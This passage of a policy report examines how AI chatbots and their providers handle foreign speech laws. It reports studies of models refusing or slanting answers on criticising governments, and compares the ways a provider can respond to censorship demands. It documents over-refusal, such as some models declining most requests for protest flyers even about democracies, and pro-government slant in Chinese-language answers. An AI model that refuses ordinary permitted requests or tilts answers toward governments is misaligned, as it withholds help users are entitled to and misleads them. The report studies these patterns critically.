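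OpenAI's policy contains some obstacles to such a demand. The company's American entity, which serves most users, may respond directly to foreign legal process only if this is consistent with US law and international human rights norms. Otherwise the foreign government must use a treaty or another official channel, much as Microsoft required for Chinese requests in 2006. A request under American law must also contain enough information to identify the account unambiguously. An exact quotation from a long and unusual prompt might meet that requirement, but a request for everyone who had asked about the crown prince should not.

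The effect of these rules depends on how OpenAI applies them and where it keeps the data and employs staff. Deleting conversations sooner would protect users even if a government found a way around the rules. But participants in the discussion pointed out that companies also use stored conversations to improve accuracy, personalise answers and detect abuse.

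## Tests of what chatbots refuse to say about governments

AI companies publish so little about pressure on their chatbots' answers that outsiders have had to test the answers. In three studies from 2026, researchers varied either the country under discussion, the language of the question or the user's location, and the answers differed each time. Only the location study could detect a country-specific policy in the strict sense, but its evidence is the weakest of the three.

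### The Oversight Board's 14,000 requests

The Oversight Board ran the study behind the Saudi flyer request in March 2026 and published it in July. It put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI:

- Two asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion: whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it.
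- Two involved violence. The model had to argue that violence against the target was justified, or write a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

The Board chose five "restrictive" countries that actively enforce laws against criticising authority: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. For comparison, it chose five "permissive" places that have no such laws or rarely enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each place, it named four targets: a high office, the person holding power, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It sent every request five times because a model can respond differently to identical wording. Including these repeats, it sent 14,000 requests, of which 476 failed for technical reasons and 13,524 produced a usable response.

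A response counted as a refusal if the model declined or wrote a neutral or flattering flyer. Software labelled the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97 per cent of a separate sample of 390.

The models refused 14 per cent of requests for critical material about permissive countries and 34 per cent of those about restrictive ones. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by compliant responses) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 3.2 because they average models that almost never refuse with models that often do. The confidence interval is wide, as expected with only ten countries, but even its lower end is a large difference.

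### The spread between models

Each model should have received 200 requests for critical material about each group of countries (2 kinds of request × 4 targets × 5 countries × 5 repetitions), so one percentage point is about two responses.

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% (about 32 of 200) | 59% (about 118) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% (14) | 35% (70) |
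| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% (8) | 30% (60) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% (2) | 30% (60) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% (60) |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% (46) | 24% (48) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The 200 requests were 40 different ones sent five times each, so always refusing one of them changes a model's score by 2.5 points. That effect is too small to explain a gap like Claude Sonnet 4's, but it is a reason to ignore small differences, such as the single point for GPT-5.2.

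Hardly any of these models had a refusal rate close to the 34 per cent average. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote everything the Board asked for, and GPT-5.2 refused at about the same rate whichever country it was asked about. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini refused often, even when the request was about a permissive country. Claude Opus 4 refused about 55 per cent of those requests, so it would often have refused to write a flyer against the British government, and GPT-5 mini refused about 31 per cent. The Board shows these two models' figures for restrictive countries only in a chart, but its overall average implies that together they refused roughly two-thirds of requests about those countries.

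The figure for GPT-5 mini depends on correcting what looks like a mistake. In its main text the Board reports that Gemini 3 Flash never refused a request for critical material, but in a table comparing Taiwan with the other permissive countries it lists refusals for that model. The appendix has no breakdown by model to settle this. However, the two figures in the table's Gemini 3 Flash row combine to 7 per cent, which is the main text's figure for DeepSeek-V3, and the DeepSeek-R1 row gives zero, which is the main text's figure for Gemini 3 Flash. The Board seems to have put the names in the six middle rows beside the wrong numbers, and the main text is probably right.

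### Taiwan and Turkey do not fit

Speech laws do not fully explain the models' refusals. The models refused 23.5 per cent of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 11 per cent for the other four permissive countries. Taiwan had the fifth-highest rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones. The Claude models account for much of Taiwan's high rate. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan (33 of 40, if none failed). Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent, but only 7.5 per cent for the other permissive countries. A general tendency to refuse requests connected with China's claim to the island would explain this, but the Board did not test this explanation.

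Turkey is the opposite case. It prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Both refused all five against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia, who is much less well known. In almost all the requests about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned criminal penalties and lese-majesty. The model may have learned to associate those kings with lese-majesty laws without learning that Turkey has a similar law.

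For the Saudi crown prince, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers, Gemini 3 Pro refused four and Llama 4 Maverick refused one. The Board did not test Egypt or the United Arab Emirates.

### Opinions and violence

The Board found no significant difference between the two groups of countries in refusals for the other two kinds of request. Models declined to give an opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups. They refused 94 per cent of the violent requests about permissive countries and 92 per cent of those about restrictive ones.

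These null results do not rule out a difference between restrictive and permissive countries. For opinions, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.43 to 1.80, so the data are compatible with a sizeable difference in either direction. For violence, the models refused so often that a difference would be hard to detect. Grok 4 Fast was an exception, refusing 89 per cent of violent requests about restrictive countries and 61 per cent of those about permissive ones.

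When models did give opinions, they were less likely to say that the user should support a restrictive government than a permissive one, and also less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. These results seem to conflict, but the models' reasoning against protest was often about danger. Of 232 responses against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent mentioned "risk" in their reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of 145 responses about permissive countries.

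That is closer to safety advice than to loyalty, but it is still misleading. The question was whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and a protest can be both justified and dangerous. A user who sees only "no" cannot tell whether it means the protest is unjustified or dangerous.

These patterns also come mostly from a few models that rarely decline to give opinions, mainly Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's responses about China favoured the authorities. So did 84 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses about China, compared with 2 per cent of its responses about Turkey. This looks like a bias towards the company's home government, which is unsurprising because DeepSeek must meet China's standard for what a chatbot should refuse.

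### What the Board's test could not show

The results are limited because the Board tested the models only in English, from an Australian address and without cloud filters. The Board also told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which probably reduced refusals. Companies have since replaced most of the models. The Board does not claim to have found the cause of the differences.

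The Board's main example of harm is that people planning a demonstration in Brisbane against events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help from a chatbot. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press report (Tang, 2026), repeats the example. But the flyer request does not match it, because the request began by stating that there was a protest in Saudi Arabia and never mentioned Australia. A model that took the request at face value was helping with a protest in a country that jails people for protesting. The limerick request did not mention a protest, so it is a fairer test of spillover. Models generally refused it less often than the flyer request.

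Meta made Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models tested, and funds the Board through an irrevocable trust that Meta does not control. The Board states that Meta had no role in the study and that Llama received the same analysis as the other models. Llama had one of the larger gaps, so the result did not favour Meta. The Associated Press asked several AI companies to comment and got no immediate replies.

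### How state media reaches a chatbot's answers

The Board tested only in English, so it could not have detected differences between languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for these differences in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. They argue that a government can influence a chatbot without contacting the company, because the model learns from a web that the government has filled with its own text. They support this argument with six studies, the first five of them about China.

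1. **Finding the text.** The researchers collected about 730,000 news articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or that an official study app had distributed. They compared these with 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long runs of words with the articles. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.
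2. **Checking commercial models.** Companies do not disclose their training data, so the researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases from memory, at least as many as for common phrases from the Chinese web.
3. **Adding more of it.** They trained a small open model, Llama 2, on additional scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state-controlled news had weaker effects.
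4. **Comparing languages.** They put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government in 75 per cent of pairs. For questions that were not about China, they chose it about half the time.
5. **Using real questions.** The pattern held for questions about Xi Jinping or the party that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.
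6. **Looking beyond China.** In 37 countries, the researchers compared answers in the national language with answers in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government.

Only the third study shows cause and effect, and only in a small model. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original Llama 2 answered that it was, but after training on scripted news, it answered that China was a democratic country. However, the researchers added the articles at the end of training, and they acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that recently added documents influence a model more. The comparison of 37 countries shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press may differ from the others in many ways that also affect what people write online.

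Still, the six studies support one another, and the explanation does not depend on any single one. The original tests date from 2023 and 2024, according to Messing, one of the researchers, but the pattern remained when the team repeated the country comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Newer models also completed the state-media phrases more often than the old ones had.

None of the 37 countries is Arab, because the researchers included a country only if at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of its language live there. They expect the effect to be strongest where one country dominates a language, so Saudi or Egyptian state media may have less influence on answers in Arabic than Chinese state media has on answers in Chinese. But many Arab governments restrict the press, so critical reporting in Arabic could be scarce even if no single state dominates the language. Someone could test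 this by asking chatbots about Egyptian prisons in both Arabic and English.

Unlike a refusal, a slanted answer withholds nothing that the provider could disclose in a notice, and users will probably not suspect that anything is wrong. The slant can also be unintentional. Margaret Roberts, another of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* that the study is "not evidence that AI companies set out to curry favor" with governments. Developers could reduce the slant by cleaning their data. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist who was not involved in the research, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices.

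### Whether the user's location matters

In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of location directly by using VPNs to send requests from 12 countries, including Saudi Arabia and Egypt. They drew the requests from a set of 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality and other subjects, which they translated into 13 languages. They collected more than 700,000 responses from 15 models. They reached eight of the models through the companies' online services and ran the others on their own computers, testing one DeepSeek model both ways.

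The researchers counted outright refusals as "hard moderation" and evasive, partial, heavily qualified or false answers as "soft moderation". The soft category is very broad. When Gemini disagreed with a claim that gay people are a burden on society, they counted the reply as moderated. Their percentages are therefore much higher than the share of questions that went unanswered, and cannot be compared with the Oversight Board's.

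Russia had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0 per cent, compared with an average of 29.8 per cent across all locations. A country's average could rise or fall just because of which models were available there, so this does not establish that the models treated users in Russia differently. Only three of the eight online models were available in Russia, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest moderation rate overall. In Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek was available.

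Comparisons are fairer among the eight countries where all eight online models were available, which include Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Among these, the researchers single out Germany and Brazil, where moderation of political content was 38 and 34 per cent above average. They do not list Saudi Arabia or Egypt as outliers. If the companies had been quietly applying local speech laws, one would expect those two countries to stand out instead.

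The best evidence for a location effect comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It moderated a set of German political statements more than 50 per cent of the time for requests from India, about 35 per cent from Germany and about 29 per cent from Brazil. Each figure is based on about 260 responses (20 statements in 13 languages), so random variation in individual answers is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the researchers reported the cases that varied most, and they sent each request only once. They also kept only ten of the 20 statements in each set constant and drew the rest at random, so up to half may have differed between countries.

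A related doctoral thesis, *Towards a better understanding of under-explored facets of Internet censorship* (Lipphardt, 2025), tried to find where such differences arise. Lipphardt told Qwen 2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which country the user was in. Its moderation rates did not change much, so Lipphardt inferred that the differences in online services probably come from rules that providers apply by location. This goes further than the evidence allows, because results from one Alibaba model are weak evidence about Google's models. Even in this test, soft moderation of hate speech ranged from 51 to 62 per cent across the countries, although no provider could apply location rules. Researchers need to know how much a model's rates vary without any effect of location before they attribute a difference to it.

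Language had a clearer effect. The models moderated 34 per cent of requests in Zulu and 22 per cent in Portuguese. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that models were trained on too little Zulu to identify what is offensive, and so respond more cautiously. Fear of the South African government is very unlikely to be the reason.

Lipphardt and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's two versions. In their detailed figures, the online service soft-moderated 26.8 per cent of responses and the downloaded model 23.2 per cent, though they reverse this result in their abstract. The small gap may come from an additional layer of filtering in the online service.

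In *Dual Standards*, the same team (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) later tested Gemini and ChatGPT from California, sending 100 sensitive statements through both the API and the ordinary web chat. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified 18 per cent of each company's web responses as moderated, compared with 9 per cent of Gemini's API responses and 13 per cent of ChatGPT's. The judges often disagreed, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If web responses are indeed moderated more often, API tests, including the Oversight Board's, may understate how often people using the ordinary apps meet a refusal. The study did not vary location, so the earlier result for Gemini in India still needs to be replicated.

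### Four explanations for uneven refusals

The remedy depends on the cause of the refusals. A company can withdraw or disclose a rule, but it would have to retrain an overly cautious model or rebalance slanted training data. If the refusals are meant to protect users, a warning might serve users better.

Deliberate country-specific rules are easiest to demonstrate in China. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, 2026) examines five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek and Baidu's, that filter users' messages, search results and answers. The researchers intercepted the traffic and found that the services sometimes sent a nearly complete answer to the user's device before blocking it. In those cases the model had already generated most of the answer, so a refusal by the model cannot explain the block.

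Nobody has published similar evidence about an American chatbot, and the Oversight Board's results for Google suggest that neither a company rule nor a name filter caused the refusals. A company rule against criticising foreign rulers would presumably cover both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only Pro refused. A filter that blocked Xi Jinping's name would have stopped all five requests for a flyer against him, but Pro refused only three. Google's consumer apps, which the Board did not test, could still have filters.

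**Learned caution** fits the irregularities better. A model that learns in post-training to refuse certain risky requests may also refuse similar ones. That would explain why models cited policies against criticising world leaders and then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump. It would also explain the results for Taiwan, which is politically sensitive but has no law for a model to copy. Bing's suppression of Chinese politicians' names in North America shows that restrictions can spread without anyone deciding to spread them. Suzor, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects.

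**Skewed training data** is the best explanation for flattering answers in Chinese, but a poor one for refusals in English. A model that had learned mainly from favourable coverage should recommend supporting restrictive governments more often, and the Board found the opposite. Training data could still contribute indirectly. Much English writing about criticising the Thai king is probably about the danger of prosecution, often in reports that condemn the law. A model could learn from these reports that such criticism is illegal, and then refuse to write it.

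**Concern for users' safety** would explain why models refused flyers more often than limericks, since people hand out flyers in the street. Models also often mentioned risk, although their stated reasons are unreliable evidence. But safety cannot explain why Llama 4 Maverick wrote four of the five flyers against the Saudi crown prince and none against the King of Cambodia, since protesters are in more danger in Saudi Arabia.

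More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model. For example, a developer might train a model to protect users and end up with one that avoids the subject altogether. The following tests would help distinguish between the explanations.

| Test | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Keep the crown prince as the target but move the protest from Riyadh to Brisbane | A sharp fall in refusals would point to concern for users' safety |
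| Send the same request many times from Riyadh and from Sydney | A steady gap, larger than the variation within each city, would point to a deliberate rule based on location |
| Ask the same question in Arabic and in English | Answers more favourable to the government in Arabic would point to training data |
| Replace the ruler with an invented king whose country bans insulting him | Refusals would point to learned caution, because no list of real rulers could include him and no real protester is at risk |
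| Compare a model before and after post-training | A slant already present beforehand would point to training data |
| Intercept the traffic between the chatbot and the user's device | A finished answer that disappears would point to a separate filter, and so to a deliberate rule |

The Brisbane test is the easiest to run because it changes one sentence of a request the Board has already written, and anyone with access to a current model could do it. Comparing a model before and after post-training is harder. Outsiders can do that only when the developer has released the earlier version, so for most commercial chatbots the companies would have to run the comparison themselves and publish the results.

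## Five ways a provider can respond, compared

A provider that faces a speech law can respond in five ways:

1. Stay out of the country, or leave it.
2. Offer the same service as elsewhere and accept a block or penalties.
3. Restrict only what a specific legal order requires, and tell users.
4. Restrict broadly, or without telling users.
5. Supply a separate national version.

Suppose a user in Cairo asks a chatbot to write a public Facebook post saying that the official inflation figure is wrong, and offers their grocery bills as evidence. Even without a speech law, a good chatbot would point out that one family's costs can rise faster than the average without making the average wrong. It could suggest a post saying that the family's food bills have risen much faster than the official rate and asking the statistics agency to explain its figure. A user in Sydney who doubts the Australian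 figure should get the same advice.

The user in Cairo also faces legal danger. In October 2024 the economist Abdel Khaleq Farouq published articles on Facebook criticising the president and the government's economic policies. Security officers arrested him two days later, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison for spreading false news, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *UN human rights experts find Egypt’s detention of political economist Abdel Khaleq* (2026). In July 2026 an appeals court upheld a one-year sentence against the activist Ahmed Douma for an article about the cabinet's decision to cut electricity use, according to AFTE's *Appeal Court upholds Ahmed Douma’s one‑year prison sentence with labor* (2026).

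Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly says he welcomes criticism of the government's performance, and that the problem is misleading news intended to damage confidence in the economy (Arab Finance's *Egypt moves to step up anti-rumor measures*). A post about inflation could count as either criticism or misleading news.

### The earlier cases by response

Companies have often changed their response. Google tried three of the five in China, and Facebook reportedly refused a demand in Egypt but gave in to one in Vietnam.

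| Response | Case | Scope | Notice | User data held locally | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Google, China, 2010 | Filtered search | Public announcement | Gmail stayed abroad | China blocked results from the Hong Kong site |
| Offer unchanged | google.com, China, before 2006 | Google removed nothing | None needed | No | Chinese internet providers censored it |
| Offer unchanged | Free Basics, Egypt, 2015 | Whole service | Reasons disputed | Unclear | Over three million people lost it |
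| Specific request, with notice | Twitter, Germany, 2012 | One account | Grey box, link to police request | Not at issue | Readable outside Germany |
| Specific request, limited notice | Netflix, Saudi Arabia, 2018 | One episode | Company statement when the press asked | Not at issue | Still on YouTube |
| Near-silent restriction | Navalny app, Russia, 2021 | One app | No full public explanation | Not at issue | Voters lost it as polling began |
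| Broad restriction | google.cn, 2006–2010 | Sites behind the firewall | General notice | Gmail and blogs stayed abroad | Better everyday search, little dissent |
| Broad restriction | Facebook, Vietnam, 2020 | Many "anti-state" posts | Published totals | Copies of popular content | Service returned, new demands followed |
| Broad restriction | X, Saudi Arabia, 2026 | At least 65 accounts | Email to account holders | Unclear | No unlawful post identified |
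| National version | Apple and Alibaba, China, 2026 | Separate models | Unclear | Unclear | Trial began |
| National version | ChatGPT with G42, UAE | Government use | Consumer promises probably don't apply | Unclear | No public sign of launch |
| Compliance with data demands | Yahoo, China, from 2002 | Account records | Yahoo cited a legal ban on disclosure | Yes | Users went to prison |

These results are not a fair basis for ranking the responses, because Germany asked much less of Twitter than Vietnam asked of Facebook. Yahoo's case did users the most harm, but it fits none of the five responses because the police wanted the company's records. A provider with the most careful content policy available could still harm its users in the same way.

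### Staying out

If the provider does not serve Egypt, the user in Cairo learns only that the chatbot is unavailable. They can still write the post, but without anyone questioning the evidence or mentioning the Penal Code.

Some people will use a chatbot even where its provider blocks access. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained software to recognise ChatGPT's style, such as its frequent use of "delve", in the abstracts of scientific preprints (papers posted before journal publication). They estimated that researchers had used ChatGPT in about 12.6 per cent of preprints by August 2023. Use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, although early users needed both an IP address and a phone number from a permitted country. This gap appeared before China's first major legal chatbot became widely available.

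Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, which is a little strong because nobody can observe how many researchers would have used ChatGPT with legal access. Researchers who write in a second language also have more use for a tool that polishes English. The gap persisted when the team compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, but those countries may differ in other ways. More than 80 per cent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, and the data end in March 2024. The study is good evidence that determined professionals get around restrictions, but weak evidence about other users, such as a shopkeeper in Cairo.

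People who get around a restriction remain subject to local law. In May 2023 police in Gansu, China, detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to invent news of a train crash, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2023). OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.

Users can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Albergotti argues that these are becoming small enough for smartphones and that dissidents could distribute versions that produce text questioning their rulers. This is a forecast, and he gives no figures for how many people use the models this way. A local model would write the inflation post without sending a record to any company, but it might not warn the user, and a model trained to Chinese standards could also have gaps on political topics.

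The best reason to stay out of a country is that the provider does not have to build censorship tools or put employees within the state's reach. This reason is strongest before launch. Once millions of people depend on a chatbot for work, leaving harms them immediately, and it does not protect old conversations if copies remain in the country.

### Offering the service unchanged

In Egypt, an unchanged chatbot might not break the law. The false-news offences leave room for private answers, so the provider can probably draft the post. The user in Cairo would get the post and, if the provider is careful, a warning. They would risk prosecution only if they published the draft or kept it to publish later.

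Defiance means that the provider refuses when Egypt orders a restriction. Refusal is easiest to defend when the order clearly can't be justified, such as a ban on all questions about inflation. The state must then give way or block the chatbot, which would make its responsibility visible to everyone. The threat of a block is credible, since Russia, Turkey and China already block some AI services, according to the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment*.

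Refusal is a poor response to a narrow order that the provider could obey with little harm, because a resulting block would hurt everyone who relies on the chatbot. It is also a poor response if the state can punish local employees or users instead of the company.

### Obeying a specific order, with notice

Until an order arrives, this response is the same as offering the service unchanged. Suppose an Egyptian court orders the provider to withhold a leaked report that estimates a much higher inflation rate. The user in Cairo would get a post based on their own bills and a notice that a document was left out because of a court order. They would know that evidence exists and could look for it elsewhere, though quoting it would be riskier than quoting the bills.

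The Global Network Initiative recommends much the same practice for AI services, with notice of each restriction where the law allows.

This response is the best default in Egypt, because the provider keeps the service running and can contest a particular decision. But it requires a specific order. If officials demand an end to "false news about the economy", the provider has to decide for itself what to block. A filter for the phrase "the inflation figure is wrong" would miss "the real number is twice what they admit" and a joke about the price of tomatoes. A filter broad enough to catch both would probably also stop a teacher from asking how inflation is measured.

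The provider should send such an order back and ask which content it covers, as OpenAI's policy allows. Even if each order is specific, a hundred of them could remove most of the evidence on a subject. Each notice would reveal only one order, so users would need published totals to see the pattern.

### Restricting broadly or silently

The user in Cairo might get a refusal to discuss "sensitive topics", or a cheerful post saying that rising prices are a challenge everywhere. The cheerful post is worse because it looks like help. The user doesn't learn about the law in either case, and may then write a more dangerous post themselves.

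Vague laws give providers a reason to over-restrict, because being accurate may not protect them. According to Reuters' *Egyptian police arrest all six journalists of investigative outlet* (2026), Egyptian police arrested all six journalists at a fact-checking outlet and accused them of spreading misinformation for the banned Muslim Brotherhood, which the outlet denied. The Committee to Protect Journalists called for their immediate release in *Egypt detains entire newsroom of Matsadaash media platform* (2026). After a threat, a provider with employees in Cairo might reasonably restrict a whole subject for a few days while it got them to safety or went to court.

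That argument supports a short restriction with an end date, but it doesn't support hiding the restriction unless disclosure is illegal or would put someone in danger. A hidden restriction is also likely to outlast the emergency, since users can't complain about something they don't know is missing. The Oversight Board similarly says that users may never notice the refusals it recorded, because they can't easily compare models or countries.

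### Supplying a national version

Suppose instead that the user in Cairo opens a chatbot that a ministry supplies. It might refuse to write the post, or write one explaining why the official figure is right. The user may not recognise this as government policy unless the chatbot's label makes it clear. The ministry may also be able to read the request, depending on the contract.

A national version can be useful. OpenAI is piloting one for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. A separate version can also keep one government's rules out of the model that everyone else uses. The Global Network Initiative advises governments that invest in their own AI systems to apply the three-part test to any measure that restricts information or expression.

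The arrangement works only while people can choose the global version. If the ministry's chatbot replaces that version, or schools require students to use the ministry's, users get the restrictions of a broad policy and may lose the provider's promises too. Business ties can make it harder for the provider to object. OpenAI's agreements in Abu Dhabi followed a meeting between Sam Altman and the emirate's crown prince, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Nothing published shows that the agreements include speech restrictions, but a company with contracts at that level has more to lose by refusing such a restriction.

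### Warning the user or refusing for them

A warning tells the user about the danger and leaves the decision to them. A refusal makes the decision for them, and it prevents the danger only if they then give up. For the inflation post, the warning could read:

> Egyptian courts have used laws against false news to jail people for posts about the economy. Careful wording may lower the risk but does not remove it. I can draft the post here, and you can decide whether to publish it.

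The warning should not estimate the sentence a user might receive. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that prosecutors questioned the researcher Ismail Iskandarani about 17 Facebook posts, then charged him with belonging to a terrorist organisation as well as spreading false news. An estimate based only on the penalties for false news would have misled him about the danger.

Warnings can also do harm. If a warning appeared whenever someone in Egypt mentioned prices, it would scare people away from lawful questions, and regular users would soon stop reading it. The provider should show it only when someone asks for help publishing something similar to what prosecutors have pursued.

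The case for holding back is stronger when the chatbot can act by itself. An AI agent with access to the user's Facebook account should not publish the post until the user has seen the warning and confirmed, which still leaves the choice with the user. Refusal is justified when the post would endanger other people, for example by naming the statistician who leaked a report, but that reason applies in every country.

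### How a notice or saved conversation could expose the user

Police may find the conversation on the user's own device. When officers arrested Farouq, they took his phone, laptop and unpublished drafts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2025). After an earlier arrest in 2018, the authorities accused him of both possessing and publishing false information, according to the submission on his behalf summarised by the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention (2026). The Egyptian rights group EIPR documented police forcing people to submit to phone searches in the street in late 2019 and January 2020, with no basis in Egyptian law.

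A saved warning could be especially damaging because Egypt's false-news offences require deliberate conduct or bad faith, and a prosecutor could use the warning to argue that the user knew the claim was doubtful. The record could also help the defence if it showed that the user had asked for evidence and corrected the draft. The user can judge better than the provider which is more likely.

The provider could therefore offer a temporary conversation before it writes the draft, and show notices on the screen without saving them to the chat history. It should not email these notices. These steps would not stop someone from taking a screenshot, and Egypt's 180-day retention rule may conflict with deleting chats promptly.

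Courts elsewhere already use chatbot records. TechSpot reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public American court cases over two years, and that the true number is probably higher. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that demands to the company for non-content data, which can connect a prompt to a person, rose from 224 in the second half of 2025 to 620 in the first half of 2026.

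Deletion protects users only if it happens before a demand arrives. Under OpenAI's policy, a valid preservation request makes the company keep a user's data for 90 days, and a second request adds another 90.

### Local staff and data centres

A government that can't reach a company's employees or computers can block the service, but it has few other ways to make the company comply. If the company has local staff, the government can threaten them instead, which draws less attention than a block. A large AI company could easily afford Egypt's basic fine for ignoring a blocking order, but the person responsible could go to prison. Russian officials made this kind of threat against Google's employees before the company removed the Navalny app.

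Moving content decisions to headquarters helps a little, because a sales manager in Cairo can then truthfully say they cannot change the model. But officials could still detain the manager to put pressure on the people who can. A provider that intends to refuse abusive orders should decide whether it needs a local office before it opens one.

A state can disrupt a service by cutting off its servers, as Vietnam did with Facebook's, and can demand the data stored on them. Governments may also require AI companies to host user data locally, a possibility the Global Network Initiative discusses alongside national AI projects.

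Keeping data abroad makes investigations harder, according to Egypt's security service. In its records on a Discord group called Gen Z002, the service wrote that foreign servers and pseudonymous accounts made members harder to identify. Amnesty International's source for this is the fact-checking outlet whose staff the police later arrested. The authorities still arrested several people linked to the group, so a foreign server does not guarantee users' safety.

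A provider can process requests inside a country for speed without keeping conversations there. Abdalla notes that encryption and private processing can also reduce what a company can see, depending on how it implements them. The user in Cairo would be safest with a chatbot that writes the post and gives the warning, and whose provider then has no conversation to hand over.

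## When complying with a speech law becomes complicity in censorship

A provider that obeys a speech law is complicit in censorship only if the state is doing wrong and the provider knowingly contributes. Withholding someone's medical records at a Saudi court's request isn't complicity, because it contributes to no wrong. When there is a wrong, complicity can still mean three things. In law, it can make a company liable to punishment or damages. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's part in a harm affects what it should do next. In ethics, complicity is a question of blame, and a company can be blamed even if it isn't legally liable. Yahoo may have been legally "off the hook" for helping to identify Shi Tao, according to *Shi Tao, Yahoo!*, a paper on the case, but good lawyering could not save it from public condemnation.

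### Aiding and abetting in the Cisco case

The usual legal form of complicity is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit an offence. According to the official commentary on Principle 17 of the Guiding Principles, international criminal courts have mostly required that the helper knowingly provide practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A stricter standard would also require the helper to want the crime to happen. The difference matters to technology companies because a company may know what the police will do with its product but care only about being paid.

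The main American test of these ideas was a suit against Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has outlawed, sued the company and two of its executives. Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarises their allegations in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco advertised its technology in China as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, won contracts for a surveillance system called the Golden Shield, and designed it partly in California. They also alleged that the system identified practitioners from their internet use and that the authorities then arrested and tortured them. The courts assumed all this to be true because the case never reached trial.

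The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. One plaintiff also sued the executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act. A trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cisco's appeal, but it did not take up the company's question about whether a helper's knowledge is enough or purpose is required, so that question remains open.

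On 23 June 2026 the justices ruled for Cisco. By six votes to three, they held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute. The majority's argument runs as follows:

1. The statute gives courts the power to hear certain cases but does not itself give anyone a right to sue.
2. In 2004, in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new claims. The international rule had to be definite and widely accepted, and allowing the suit had to be prudent.
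3. It is never prudent, because such suits always risk affecting foreign policy and because creating rights to sue is Congress's job.
4. If victims cannot sue over the main violation, they cannot sue anyone for aiding it.

The majority did not change three old grounds concerning piracy, ambassadors and safe conducts. It also held that the torture act, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture, does not cover those who merely help. Eight of the nine justices agreed with that result.

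Sotomayor answered that judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had filed no objection to the suit. This is a good answer to the claim that the Cisco case would have damaged relations with China, but a weaker one to the majority's other reason, that judges should not create rights to sue at all.

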